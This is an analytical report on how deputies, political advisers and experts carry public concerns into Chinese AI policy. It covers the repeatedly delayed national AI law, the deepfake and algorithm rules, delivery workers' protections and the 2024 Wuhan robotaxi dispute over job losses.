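Public comment begins only once an agency has written a draft, but deputies to the National People's Congress and political advisers in the CPPCC can ask for action on AI before then. Many do so every March at the Two Sessions, when both bodies meet in Beijing. A single deputy or adviser can't force the government to act, but can usually get a written answer.

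Ordinary voters elect deputies only at the township and county levels. Those deputies elect the congress above them, and so on up to the provincial congresses, which choose most of the NPC's members (2,878 in March 2026). The Party oversees nominations at every stage. Changhao Wei, who edits the website NPC Observer, thinks loyalty now matters more in the selection. In Table.Media's *The People's Congress has never rejected anything*, Wei recalls that approval of the top court's and prosecutors' reports once fell to around 80%, which was very low for China. He says such protest votes have since become rarer.

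Political advisers are appointed rather than elected. The Party, the minor parties it permits, official mass organisations and professional sectors nominate candidates. The Party's United Front Work Department helps to vet them, and the CPPCC's leadership approves the list. This process brings in many scientists and business people, who may know a lot about AI but do not answer to constituents.

| | Deputy's bill | Deputy's suggestion | CPPCC proposal |
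|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit it | A delegation, or at least 30 deputies | One deputy | One political adviser, or a group |
| What it asks for | Action by the legislature, nearly always a new or amended law | Action by a Party or state body, usually a ministry | Action by a Party or state body |
| Who answers | An NPC special committee, after asking ministries for their views | The body that handles it | The body that handles it |
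| Number | 226 in March 2026 | 9,160 in March 2025 | Several thousand a year |

### From submission to reply

NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) follows a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Law that a group of deputies submitted in March 2023. The sponsors argued that AI raised urgent problems of safety, ethics and privacy. They wanted a law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics, set up a supervision system and promote international cooperation.

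The full NPC never debated the bill. The session's presiding body can put a deputies' bill on the agenda, but it has done so during a session only once in 45 years, in 1993, for a bill on preparations for Hong Kong's handover. Sessions follow a fixed plan, and only about half of deputies' bills include a draft text. The AI bill went instead to the special committee for education, science, culture and public health, which asked the relevant government agencies for their views.

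In its reply, the committee disclosed that agencies had done preliminary research on AI legislation, including on privacy and liability for harm. It promised to study the main issues and urge the agencies to speed up drafting, so that the law could enter an annual legislative plan "when the conditions are ripe".

Committees often use that phrase. In the same year, the NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee (2023) handled 51 bills and gave 30 of them much the same answer. One of the 30 was a proposed Big Data Law, which the NDRC praised as objective, thorough and clearly argued before promising further work on data policy. Ministries rarely reject proposals outright. When deputies proposed a law on drones and other low-flying aircraft in 2025, regulators agreed "in principle" but said the industry was still in transition and that no country yet had mature experience to draw on. Changhao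 Wei explains in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* that the regulators were suggesting a comprehensive law would be premature.

A suggestion usually skips the committee stage. The NPC's staff send it to the responsible body, which has three months to reply, or six if the matter is difficult. Zhu and Ma (2025), in the state newspaper Legal Daily, describe a successful suggestion by Bamo Qubumo, a scholar of ethnic literature. In 2023 Bamo suggested revising the law on intangible cultural heritage, and the revision later entered the legislature's five-year plan as a second-tier project. However, Bamo has a seat on the Standing Committee and has advised the government on getting the Spring Festival onto the UN's heritage list, so is not a typical citizen's representative.

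CPPCC proposals are handled similarly. Miao Wei, a former industry minister who now sits on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, argued in the People's Daily in March 2026 that several ministries should jointly plan for AI emergencies and hold regular drills. If a political adviser submitted this idea as a formal proposal, a CPPCC committee would decide whether to accept it. If accepted, the proposal would go to the responsible body, perhaps the CAC or the industry ministry, which would discuss it with the adviser and reply in writing. The CPPCC couldn't make the proposal law or require anyone to hold drills.

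The official success rates are high. All 9,160 suggestions from the 2025 session went to a total of 211 organisations and received an answer, according to China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025). In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, the legislature's chairman, Zhao (2026), said that the authorities had resolved, or scheduled for resolution, 75.4% of the issues raised, a figure that includes problems officials have only promised to fix.

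The results for bills are also less impressive than they look. Deputies proposed 145 legislative projects in 2025. Zhao reported that 27 of them had passed or gone forward for review and another 50 were in a legislative plan, which together is a little over half. But Changhao Wei (2025) points out in *The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills* that more than 60% of the bills concerned projects already in the Standing Committee's plans, so many deputies were asking for laws that the leadership had already decided to write.

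### Whom do deputies represent?

In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), the political scientist Rory Truex compared NPC deputies' proposals with what citizens wanted and found "representation within bounds". Deputies took up their constituents' concerns on everyday matters such as health and education, but kept quiet on sensitive ones such as political reform. This suits the leadership, which learns about grievances without giving its opponents a platform.

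Melanie Manion's *Information for Autocrats* (2015) draws on interviews and surveys of thousands of deputies and citizens to study township, county and city congresses. She found that voters tended to nominate people they trusted to look after the community, while the Party picked people for competence and loyalty. Once elected, both kinds of deputy worked hard to get roads, water supplies and other local public goods for their areas.

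Both books rely mostly on evidence from before Xi tightened control. If their findings still hold, deputies should be able to raise AI job losses safely, at least while they blame technology or employers and not the Party. They should also be able to raise the risk of AI escaping human control, since Xi himself has spoken of AI's risks. But local deputies are most effective on problems that a local government can solve. A deputy who represents taxi drivers might persuade a city to limit its robotaxis, but couldn't get AI Plus changed.

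More than 500 deputies in the 2008 to 2012 congress ran companies. In a 2014 article, Truex compared listed companies whose chief executives were deputies with otherwise similar companies, and estimated that a seat added 1.5 percentage points to a company's annual stock returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin. The benefit seemed to come mainly from the position's prestige, and not necessarily from influence over policy. An executive who makes a well-publicised proposal about AI may therefore gain from it even if ministries ignore it.

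Deputies sometimes respond to public anger. In early 2022, after a video of a woman chained in a shed in Xuzhou caused outrage across China, deputies submitted many bills to increase the penalties for buying trafficked women. The bills had strong public support, according to NPC Observer. No comparable scandal has yet driven deputies to act on AI.

The legislature has since made it harder to submit a bill. Deputies introduced an average of 465 bills a year between 2013 and 2022, but only 269 in 2025. The 226 introduced in 2026 were the fewest in at least two decades, according to Changhao Wei's *2025 Recording & Review Report*. The most likely reason for the decline is stricter vetting. Since 2020 the Standing Committee has worked to ensure that submissions meet "political standards", and it has arranged for government bodies to brief deputies and recommend topics for future proposals. The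 number of suggestions has not fallen, probably because deputies can submit them without co-sponsors, which makes them harder to monitor.

This vetting makes it even harder to tell who influences whom. If a deputy asks for an AI rule and a ministry issues it a year later, the ministry itself may have recommended the topic.

### The AI law that hasn't arrived

The AI law is the best test of what deputies can do, because they have asked for it repeatedly and officials keep saying they agree. The government planned to write one before deputies had much chance to push for it. Scholars also wanted a law, and in March 2024 seven law schools published a complete draft for legislators to consider, as Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) notes. But official promises then weakened.

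| Date | Source of the promise | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council's legislative plans | Send a draft AI law to the legislature |
| Late 2023 | NPC special committee | Study the issues and urge agencies to draft faster |
| March 2025 | Standing Committee's work report | Intensify research on laws for AI and other emerging fields |
| 2025 | Standing Committee's legislative plan | A "preliminary review project", with no commitment to review it that year |
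| March 2026 | Standing Committee's work report | Strengthen "legislative research" on AI |
| March 2026 | Justice minister He Rong | Accelerate research and legislation on AI |
| April 2026 | Preview of the Standing Committee's 2026 plan | 34 bills due for review, with no AI law among those named |
| November 2026 | NDRC official | Accelerate comprehensive AI legislation |

*Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025) reports the March 2025 promise. The entry for the 2025 plan relies on a weaker source, BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. If BABL AI is right, the law had at least reached the legislature's waiting list.

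The BABL AI headline is misleading, however, because the NPC as a body had proposed nothing. The headline refers to bills that groups of deputies had submitted in March 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* reports that the bills got wide attention only on 17 June, when Legal Daily put them on its front page under a headline about "multiple" deputies wanting an AI law. An official newspaper would be unlikely to do this if the leadership disliked the idea, but that doesn't mean a law was on its way.

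A summary by the law firm Merits & Tree (2025) describes one of these bills, which the Shanghai deputy Quan Heng and others sponsored. They argued that existing laws each covered a single element of AI, such as data, and that local rules like Shanghai's couldn't deal with a technology used across the whole country. They wanted four levels of regulation:

- a ban on certain uses of AI
- strict supervision of high-risk systems
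- transparency duties for systems that might mislead people
- lighter treatment of low-risk systems

This closely resembles the European Union's AI Act. The sponsors also asked for public funding for AI research, rules on legal liability, and assessments of AI's effects on society. These assessments could cover job losses, though the summary doesn't mention employment or loss of control.

The legislature did act on AI in October 2025, but through an amendment it was already making to the Cybersecurity Law. The draft that went to its second reading on 24 October provided for state support for basic research, algorithms and infrastructure, along with better ethical standards, closer monitoring of risks and stronger safety regulation, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, said the aim was to balance AI development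 and security, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025). The Standing Committee passed the amendment on 28 October, and it took effect in January 2026.

The amendment shares only some general aims with what Quan and the other sponsors wanted. It has no risk levels and no assessment of social effects. It gives regulators a basis in national law for the AI supervision they were already doing under departmental rules, but gives worried citizens nothing new to rely on.

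It also reduced the pressure for a separate law. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, concluded in March that a comprehensive law did not look imminent and that the legislature would more likely keep adding AI provisions to existing laws. The Standing Committee's promise of "legislative research" was practically the same as the year before, except that it now covered AI in a separate sentence. According to Changhao Wei, the special committees' replies to the 2025 bills contained no meaningful news about the AI law.

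The outlook changed on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's innovation and high-tech department, told a press conference that the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, as Caixin reported. Wang also promised faster work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, plus safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

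As of that announcement, China still had no national AI law, and Caixin's report gives no date for a draft. A bill would have to go to the Standing Committee, which normally reviews bills two or three times and publishes them for comment. Citizens would then have their first formal chance to comment on a national law devoted to AI.

Xing Binwen, a law professor at Jilin University, reviewed committee reports on 10,072 deputies' bills from 1983 to 2015 and found that bills can have indirect effects. According to NPC Observer's account of the study, they can get a law onto the official agenda, keep attention on a slow project, and force ministries to report their progress every year. In 2021, a bill on protecting China's fertile black soil led an NPC committee to submit a draft law within months. By contrast, deputies asked for years for a law to replace the household registration rules of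 the 1950s. A committee accepted in 2002 that a new law was needed, but it only became a formal project in a five-year plan in 2023.

So far, the AI law looks more like the household registration case than the black soil one. Deputies' bills didn't stop the government from downgrading it after 2024, and it became urgent again because the NDRC, the economic planning agency, wanted a law for its own reasons. The bills probably kept the idea respectable and made it easier for the NDRC to revive. It is hard to credit them with more, especially since legislators, scholars and ministries had all supported a law in principle from the start.

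### Whose interests do the AI proposals serve?

AI was one of the most popular subjects at the 2025 session. *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) describes deputies and political advisers calling for more regulation to prevent abuse. The people who attracted the most attention were often executives whose companies make AI or sell protection against it.

Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, is an NPC deputy. In March 2025 he called for tougher action against people who use AI to copy someone's face or voice. He had a personal interest in the issue, since fake clips of his voice had spread online the previous autumn. Many ordinary people had a personal interest too, and they are far less able than a billionaire to defend themselves against a scam.

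Within days of the session's end, the CAC issued its final rules on labelling AI-generated content, which matched Lei's proposal. But the CAC had published its draft about six months before the proposal and barely changed it afterwards, so the proposal came too late to explain the rules. Lei also wanted a separate law on the subject, which would be a better test of the proposal's influence, but China has not passed one.

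Liu Qingfeng, a deputy and the chairman of the AI company iFlytek, proposed special insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. This would help workers and is more generous than the retraining that state media usually recommend, but it would also help iFlytek. Companies can sell more AI if the people it replaces have an income, and a public insurance scheme could spread the cost well beyond the companies that profit. iFlytek's interest is no reason to reject the idea, but a worker might have asked for limits on layoffs instead.

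The Five-Year Plan that the NPC approved in March 2026 provides for reskilling, help with keeping or finding work, and monitoring of AI's effects on the labour market. The Concordia AI newsletter's review of all 30 of the plan's references to AI mentions no separate insurance. Liu may have added to the pressure for action on jobs, but the government adopted the cheaper and vaguer kinds of help that many people were already recommending.

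Ma Yide, a law professor and deputy, proposed in 2026 that the authorities require assessments of AI's impact on employment. Ma has no AI company to promote, and the proposal could be costly for AI companies. If employers had to pass an assessment before replacing staff, workers would have some protection in advance, whereas with monitoring the government only counts jobs after they are lost. Here too, influence is hard to show, because the human resources ministry had promised a policy on AI and jobs two months before the session. The policy would point clearly to Ma's proposal only if it made assessments compulsory.

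Deputies and advisers raised catastrophic risk in 2026 as well. Qi Xiangdong, a political adviser who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Zhou Hongyi, another political adviser and the founder of the security company 360, warned of AI "hacker agents". Zong Qiang, an NPC deputy from China Telecom, said malicious code and live voice fakes were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100%. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, all three recommended using AI for cyber defence, which Qi's and Zhou's companies sell.

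They may be right about the danger, even though they would profit from the warning, because security companies see attacks before most people do. But their financial interest probably affects the remedy they propose. Qi-Anxin would benefit from more spending on AI defences even if those defences failed to keep a powerful AI system under control, and its sales would benefit less from a limit on how powerful such systems could become.

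Qi did not introduce the subject to the leadership either. The Five-Year Plan published at the same session included risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, in language very close to Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters at the session that AI must remain under human control. The influence of Miao Wei's call for regular emergency drills would be easier to trace, because the call is more specific than anything in the newsletter's account of the plan. If ministries began holding such drills, Miao could plausibly claim some credit, although a former industry minister has better ways of reaching ministries than a CPPCC proposal.

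## How do expert advisers carry concerns into AI policy?

Expert advisers are the scholars, scientists and policy researchers whom officials consult, formally or informally. They sometimes write parts of the rules on AI themselves, whereas deputies and political advisers ask other people to write them. The CAC relies heavily on expert advisers because its staff know more about controlling online content than about how AI works. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in one early meeting about algorithms, CAC officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company representatives had to explain their systems with metaphors.

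Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes the path from a problem to a rule as a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- **Real-world conditions.** A new technology or a scandal gives officials something to fix, and the state of the economy limits what they can afford to do about it.
- **Ideology.** The views of Xi and the Party determine whether officials see the change as a problem, and rule out some solutions.
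- **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do.
- **The bureaucracy.** Ministries bargain over the text, and some add provisions of their own.

Ideas often "pinball" back and forth between these layers instead of moving through them in order, so the funnel works better as a list of who can change or block a proposal than as a timetable. Sheehan built it by tracing the contents of finished rules backwards. This is a good way to find out where a rule came from, but it misses public worries that never led to one.

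### How deepfakes became "deep synthesis"

All four layers played a part in the deepfake rules. In February 2019, someone using the name Face Change Bro replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi, in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video went viral, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. Face Change Bro deleted it within two days and apologised. In April, a legislative subcommittee working on China's civil code proposed banning the use of information technology to fabricate someone's likeness. It said "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping.

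The CAC had meanwhile turned to experts. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body that links companies, universities and government, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee, led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, held workshops with academics and leading internet companies. In January 2020 it began asking companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send in recommendations.

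Public anger grew again in August 2019 over Zao, a face-swapping app that reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days. Critics worried about privacy and misinformation. In November the CAC issued rules that banned the use of deep learning to make fake news and required clear labels on false video and audio. Sheehan thinks these rules were probably a rushed response to Zao. They were vague about which uses of AI they covered, so the CAC still needed better rules.

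Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, had good reason to worry about regulation of AI-generated media, which its streaming platforms, film studio and online games could all use. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report that called it "amateur and unscientific" to use the word "deepfake" for all such media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The report discussed fraud and misinformation at some length but advised governments not to rush into regulation.

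Sheehan found that the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it listed subjects that needed new rules. But the draft the CAC published in January 2022 used "deep synthesis" and didn't contain "deepfake".

It is unclear how the new term got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or the drafters may have chosen it because it was more accurate. The change may also have partly backfired on Tencent. Regulators had been worried mainly about swapped faces, while Tencent's report described many other uses of the technology. The final rules covered those too, including AI-generated text, although regulators may have planned broad rules anyway.

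The CAC and the industry and public security ministries signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One provision closely matches public complaints from 2019. It requires companies to prompt users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice. So the public got some of what it wanted, but a technology company supplied the rules' name and possibly their scope.

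### How advisers reach the people who write the rules

Drafting is the most direct way for an expert to influence a rule. According to Sheehan, officials may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation. Many only give general feedback, but some write sections of the text, occasionally as members of a formal "expert drafting small group". The CAC has over a dozen bureaus, and the head of the bureau in charge of a regulation may rely on experts they already know. The bureau's draft then goes to the rest of the CAC and to other ministries before the public sees it.

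Ministries also have standing committees of experts. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the science ministry's committee on AI governance, which brings together ministry officials and experts from government-affiliated think tanks to develop an ethical framework for AI research. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, has chaired it, and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has been a member. In October 2023 a committee on AI safety was formed under the CAC. It has members from 58 organisations, and its founders included Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business.

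SenseTime, Tencent, Xiaomi and iFlytek all have people on the main cybersecurity standards committee, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek. Technical standards can matter more than the rules they support. Under a draft standard from October 2023, objectionable content must make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and a model must answer acceptably more than 90% of the time on sensitive subjects such as politics, race and gender. The generative AI rules contain no such numbers.

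Researchers at state-funded institutes also advise the Party and government through secret internal reports, known as *zhuanbao*. In *Motivated to Be Policy Entrepreneurs*, Ye and Xue (2025) studied these researchers through interviews and participant observation. They found that political reforms since 2012 had changed the incentives at the institutes, so experts now write the reports partly for money, promotion and reputation.

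A leader who likes a report may write a comment on it, called a *pishi*. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study of Chinese think tanks by the German research institute MERICS, explains that think tanks compete for these comments because they serve as a measure of influence. Leaders also use them to request research on particular topics. An internal report on AI could therefore be an expert's warning or a response to a leader's request. Since the reports are secret, outsiders can't tell how many concern AI or mention what the public thinks.

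A few experts address the leadership in person, as invited lecturers at the Politburo's regular study sessions. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured at its session on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. But leaders choose the topic, and they may already have decided to act. In October 2006, for example, two experts lectured the Politburo on health care four months after the State Council decided on a new round of health reform.

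Legal scholars can also draft a complete law and publish it in the hope that the government borrows from it. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research body, released the second version of its model AI law in 2024. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe its approach as light-handed. Officials would closely control the kinds of AI on a "negative list" and leave the rest mostly alone. The law would also provide state support for computing infrastructure and training.

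Chen Tianhao, a Tsinghua professor and one of the drafters, explained that companies offering AI services would not be jointly liable with the model's developer if they had met duties such as labelling AI-generated content. The drafters took this idea from recent rulings of the Guangzhou Internet Court. They also borrowed from the EU's AI Act, particularly its risk tiers and its treatment of open-source models. These ideas mostly address questions that lawyers and companies ask.

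Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, helped write the competing draft from the seven law schools. Qiao-Franco and van Beek warn that scholars' drafts on similar subjects have had very different outcomes, so publishing one does not guarantee influence.

### When do experts go public?

Most of these channels are private, and Chinese experts generally prefer it that way. In *Behavioral Patterns of Expert Participation in Social Policy Changes in China* (2011), the public policy scholar Zhu Xufeng explains that experts who speak out publicly risk offending the government and attracting public criticism. They therefore tend to turn to the media only when private advice has failed or they have no private access.

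Zhu's theory predicts what experts will do from two features of the policy they want. The first is whether it would hurt people or organisations with close ties to the decision-makers, such as ministries, local governments or big state companies, which can block advice early. The second is whether officials need specialist knowledge to make the decision. The table uses the English names from Zhu (2013), *POLICY CHANGE AND EXPERT INVOLVEMENT IN CHINA*.

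| | Well-connected losers | No well-connected losers |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials need expertise** | Outside-in enlightenment: experts win over the public, then officials ask for their help (urban health care) | Linear access: experts advise privately and officials listen (rural health insurance) |
| **Officials don't need expertise** | Locked-out: officials ignore the experts (affordable housing) | Deprofessionalised campaign: experts act as ordinary citizens (ending the detention of migrants and beggars) |

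In 2001, researchers reported through internal channels that medical costs had bankrupted a third of poor rural households, and they chose not to publish the finding. The health ministry stood to gain from a bigger insurance scheme, and from 2003 the central government paid 10 yuan a year towards each member's cover in poorer regions. By September 2008 the scheme had 814 million members.

Ge Yanfeng, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, had a harder time with urban health care. In March 2005 Ge's team concluded in internal reports that China's health reforms had basically failed. Some in the government disagreed, and the leadership ignored the reports. In July Ge gave the findings to the media, which caused a national argument. The health ministry tried to steer the discussion away from whether the reforms had worked, but this drew more criticism. A year later, the State Council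 agreed to start again and was soon considering ten competing plans from universities, consultants and international organisations.

Zhu chose one case for each type, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't really test it. All of them date from before Xi took power, when it was probably safer for experts to criticise a ministry in the press. Zhu used only published sources, partly because experts may exaggerate or play down their influence in interviews.

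AI policy is usually complicated enough for officials to want expert help, so on Zhu's theory the experts' approach should depend on who would lose from a policy. Deepfakes look like a case of linear access, because few powerful organisations had much to lose from labels on face-swaps and the CAC sought advice. In 2023, by contrast, scholars criticised the draft generative AI rules in print, but the CAC had asked for comments, so they were hardly pressuring it.

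The best example of outside-in enlightenment in AI policy concerns food delivery. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying delivery workers whose routes, deadlines and pay were set by algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long article about riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid being late. It described a rider who saw a colleague die and did not stop because his own order was late. The article went viral, and the public grew angry at Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98% of the market.

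In July 2021, seven agencies told delivery platforms not to use "the strictest algorithm" when setting delivery times. The following month, the CAC included protections for workers' pay and rest in its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who helped draft those rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for these protections. This is unusually direct evidence of public concern changing an AI rule, although the advisers' accounts are the only evidence of what happened inside the CAC.

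The case doesn't fit Zhu's theory perfectly. A journalist took the research to the public, and there is no sign that the sociologists had first tried and failed to persuade officials privately. The platforms were also less able to resist than companies of their size normally are, because Beijing was already cracking down on the technology industry. The change may not have helped the workers much. Both companies said they had loosened their deadlines, but Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work remains gruelling and insecure.

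If the theory holds for other AI issues, an expert who wants limits on layoffs caused by AI may be excluded from policymaking. Companies and local governments would object, and officials don't need a scientist to tell them how to restrict dismissals. Experts worried about catastrophic risk could probably work privately as long as they asked for research and monitoring, but a request to limit how powerful AI systems may become would draw much better-connected opponents.

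### Do the rules serve society or the Party?

In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) argues that Chinese regulators stepped in each time a technology "began to generate tangible social concerns", from recommendation algorithms to AI companions. Zhang says the rules deal with "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Zhang knows the process well but had reasons to present it favourably, having helped to shape it and written the article for a think tank run by the state-owned China Daily.

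Zhang also doesn't say whose concerns they were. The concerns Zhang lists behind the algorithm rules include information bubbles, the manipulation of public opinion and unfair competition. Sheehan traces the rules to the Party's quarrel with Toutiao, a popular news app owned by ByteDance. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The People's Daily published a rebuttal the same month. In September 2017 its website ran three articles on consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms, and in April 2018 the CAC had the app removed from app stores for three weeks.

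Users also complained about problems such as misleading medical advertisements. But Sheehan thinks the core problem for the Party was that an algorithm now decided which stories people saw, so there was no editor to hold responsible. The rules came to cover delivery workers only after the CAC had decided to regulate.

Chen and Xu's position in *State, Society, and Market* is closer to Zhang's. They argue that the state, companies and society produce China's AI rules together, and that the government's fear of losing power can't explain important parts of those rules. Their evidence comes from laws, policy papers, industry documents and companies' codes of conduct on two subjects, the protection of minors and the regulation of online content.

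Chen and Xu's main objection is to how other scholars explain Chinese policy. If a policy helps the economy, these scholars say the Party adopted it because growth keeps the Party in power. If it makes ordinary people's lives better, they say the Party adopted it because contented people are less likely to rebel. Chen and Xu are right to object, because an explanation that fits every possible policy can't be tested. Parents' worries about gaming, for example, can be a real cause of a rule even if the Party also benefits.

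The scholars Chen and Xu criticise focus mainly on control and the state's goals. By their account, Jinghan Zeng treats AI as part of a package of digital tools that the government uses both to improve public services and to strengthen its control. Anu Bradford describes the Chinese model as state-driven, in contrast to a market-driven American model and a rights-driven European one. Huw Roberts and colleagues give the public a larger role. They think the government wants to support innovation and increase central control, but also to respond to populism and use it.

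Chen and Xu chose subjects on which public and private actors visibly interact, and on which the Party and most parents want much the same thing. It is therefore hard to tell from their cases how much influence society has when it disagrees with the Party. They accept that politically sensitive subjects need separate study.

Sheehan points out that China's AI rules offer citizens real protection from companies but not from the party-state. Even delivery workers got help only on the government's terms. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser while officials were working on protections for riders. The Party's interest in control seems to determine which demands are acceptable, and often which technology gets regulated first. Within those limits, people outside government can contribute ideas that the CAC would probably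 not have thought of.

The Carnegie Endowment takes a similar middle position, ranking control of information as the overriding goal of Chinese AI regulation and dealing with AI's effects on people second. It also considers debate on AI unusually open for China, perhaps because the subject is technical and new, and ministries haven't had decades to become entrenched in their positions.

### Whose worries do experts pass on?

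The delivery case shows that experts can convey a public concern fairly accurately. Riders complained about deadlines and pay, sociologists documented those complaints, and the final rules mention both pay and rest.

The algorithm registry, a government database in which companies must file details of their algorithms, reflects public concerns less faithfully. In 2016 a student died after a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. Amid the outcry, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry so that the public and regulators could tell whether Baidu was tampering with search results for money. During the consultations on the 2021 rules, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. Sheehan isn't sure which of these ideas inspired the CAC.

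Experts responded to public anger about dangerous medical advertisements by proposing transparency, and regulators turned the proposal into a means of supervision. The CAC's registry helps the government check on companies, whereas New York's directory helps citizens check on their government. The CAC publishes only a fraction of what companies file, and since 2023 it has used the registry almost as a licensing system for generative AI.

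Officials may also choose advisers who already agree with them. China has more than 1,900 think tanks, but since 2013 the leadership has told them to follow the Party. The Unirule Institute of Economics, a respected independent think tank that favoured market reforms, had to close in 2019. Only 29 institutions have the "high-end" status that lets them send work to the top leaders, and MERICS reports that all 29 are official think tanks, public universities or institutes attached to one of these. Experts further from the state can still have influence. An article in War on the Rocks finds that some of them shaped China's policy on global economic governance, though the state was signalling strong demand for their ideas at the time.

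Experts who work for the state sometimes criticize its policies. Ge Yanfeng declared the State Council's health reforms a failure while working for it. MERICS thinks official think tanks may still argue frankly in internal discussions that only the elite can hear. An adviser could therefore repeat the Party's line in China Daily while disagreeing with it in an internal report.

Which advisers officials choose probably matters more than whether those advisers distort concerns, since the choice determines which concerns are raised at all. Sociologists happened to have studied the riders for years before the public became angry, so a journalist had solid research to use. Companies don't depend on such chance, because their staff already sit on the committees. But officials can't fully control what their chosen advisers worry about. If policy experts have become anxious about AI and jobs at about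 the same time as everyone else, as Sheehan believes, ministries will hear that fear from people they trust, even if those people have never consulted workers.

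## Did fear of losing jobs to AI change policy?

Job losses are the best test of public influence on Chinese AI policy because many people fear them, the workers most at risk could strike or protest, and the government has announced several measures on AI and employment since 2025. It is harder to tell whether the fear helped produce those measures and whether they changed much.

### The robotaxi dispute in Wuhan

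In 2024 Baidu was rolling out robotaxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. In late June a local taxi company published a letter complaining about its shrinking margins and its drivers' falling incomes. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, according to Sheehan, but the passages about robotaxis caused an argument online. In them, the company accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, using the usual Chinese metaphor for a livelihood.

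A couple of weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who wasn't seriously injured. People online disagreed about the accident, but it drew more attention to the argument about rice bowls, which became one of the top topics on Chinese social media.

One of Sheehan's contacts described the unconfirmed strike, saying that drivers got together to hail robotaxis repeatedly and cancel at the last minute, which effectively paralysed the service. Sheehan notes that censors rarely remove every trace of an event, which counts against the story. He still gives it some credence because an online argument alone seems too small a cause for such a strong reaction from officials.

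The clearest reaction was a temporary freeze on Apollo Go's growth. Scanlon reports that the authorities stopped approving new vehicles and blocked the service from expanding to more cities for several months in the second half of 2024. Scanlon's account differs slightly from Sheehan's: in Scanlon's, taxi drivers petitioned the city, while in Sheehan's, a company published a letter. If the report of the freeze is accurate, the government changed its actions as well as its rhetoric. Public anger about jobs is a likely reason, but regulators may also have paused approvals because a robotaxi had just hit someone.

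Food delivery may be a similar case. In November 2025 an industry representative told Scanlon that Meituan had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. This account is secondhand, and Meituan could have had commercial reasons for going slowly.

Wuhan's larger effect was on how officials thought. Several influential people in China's AI policy community independently told Sheehan that the dispute made officials take both job losses and the public's fear of them seriously. This is good evidence by the standards of Chinese politics, though the sources work in the same small field and may have picked up the explanation from one another.

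National policy documents took longer to change. In September 2024, about two months after the outcry, the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework still described AI vaguely as "transforming traditional views on employment". The second version, a year later, warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Most of the first version may have been written before the dispute. Even so, other things could have changed officials' minds in the year between the two versions.

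### Employment risk assessments

The first major policy on AI and jobs was part of the AI Plus plan, which called for faster AI adoption in virtually every industry. The State Council released the plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), in August 2025. The Chinese text set a target of more than 70% uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

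One sentence dealt with the risk to workers, calling for stronger "employment risk assessments" of AI applications, which would estimate how a new use of AI might affect jobs. It also called for officials to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs and to reduce the harm to employment.

Sheehan first assumed that nobody would carry out these assessments. But a couple of months later, a standards group finalised a national standard that included guidance on assessing the employment effects of generative AI. The guidance was very general and voluntary. Sheehan points out that China's labelling rules began in much the same way, as a barely enforced requirement in 2021 that regulators made more precise over the next four years.

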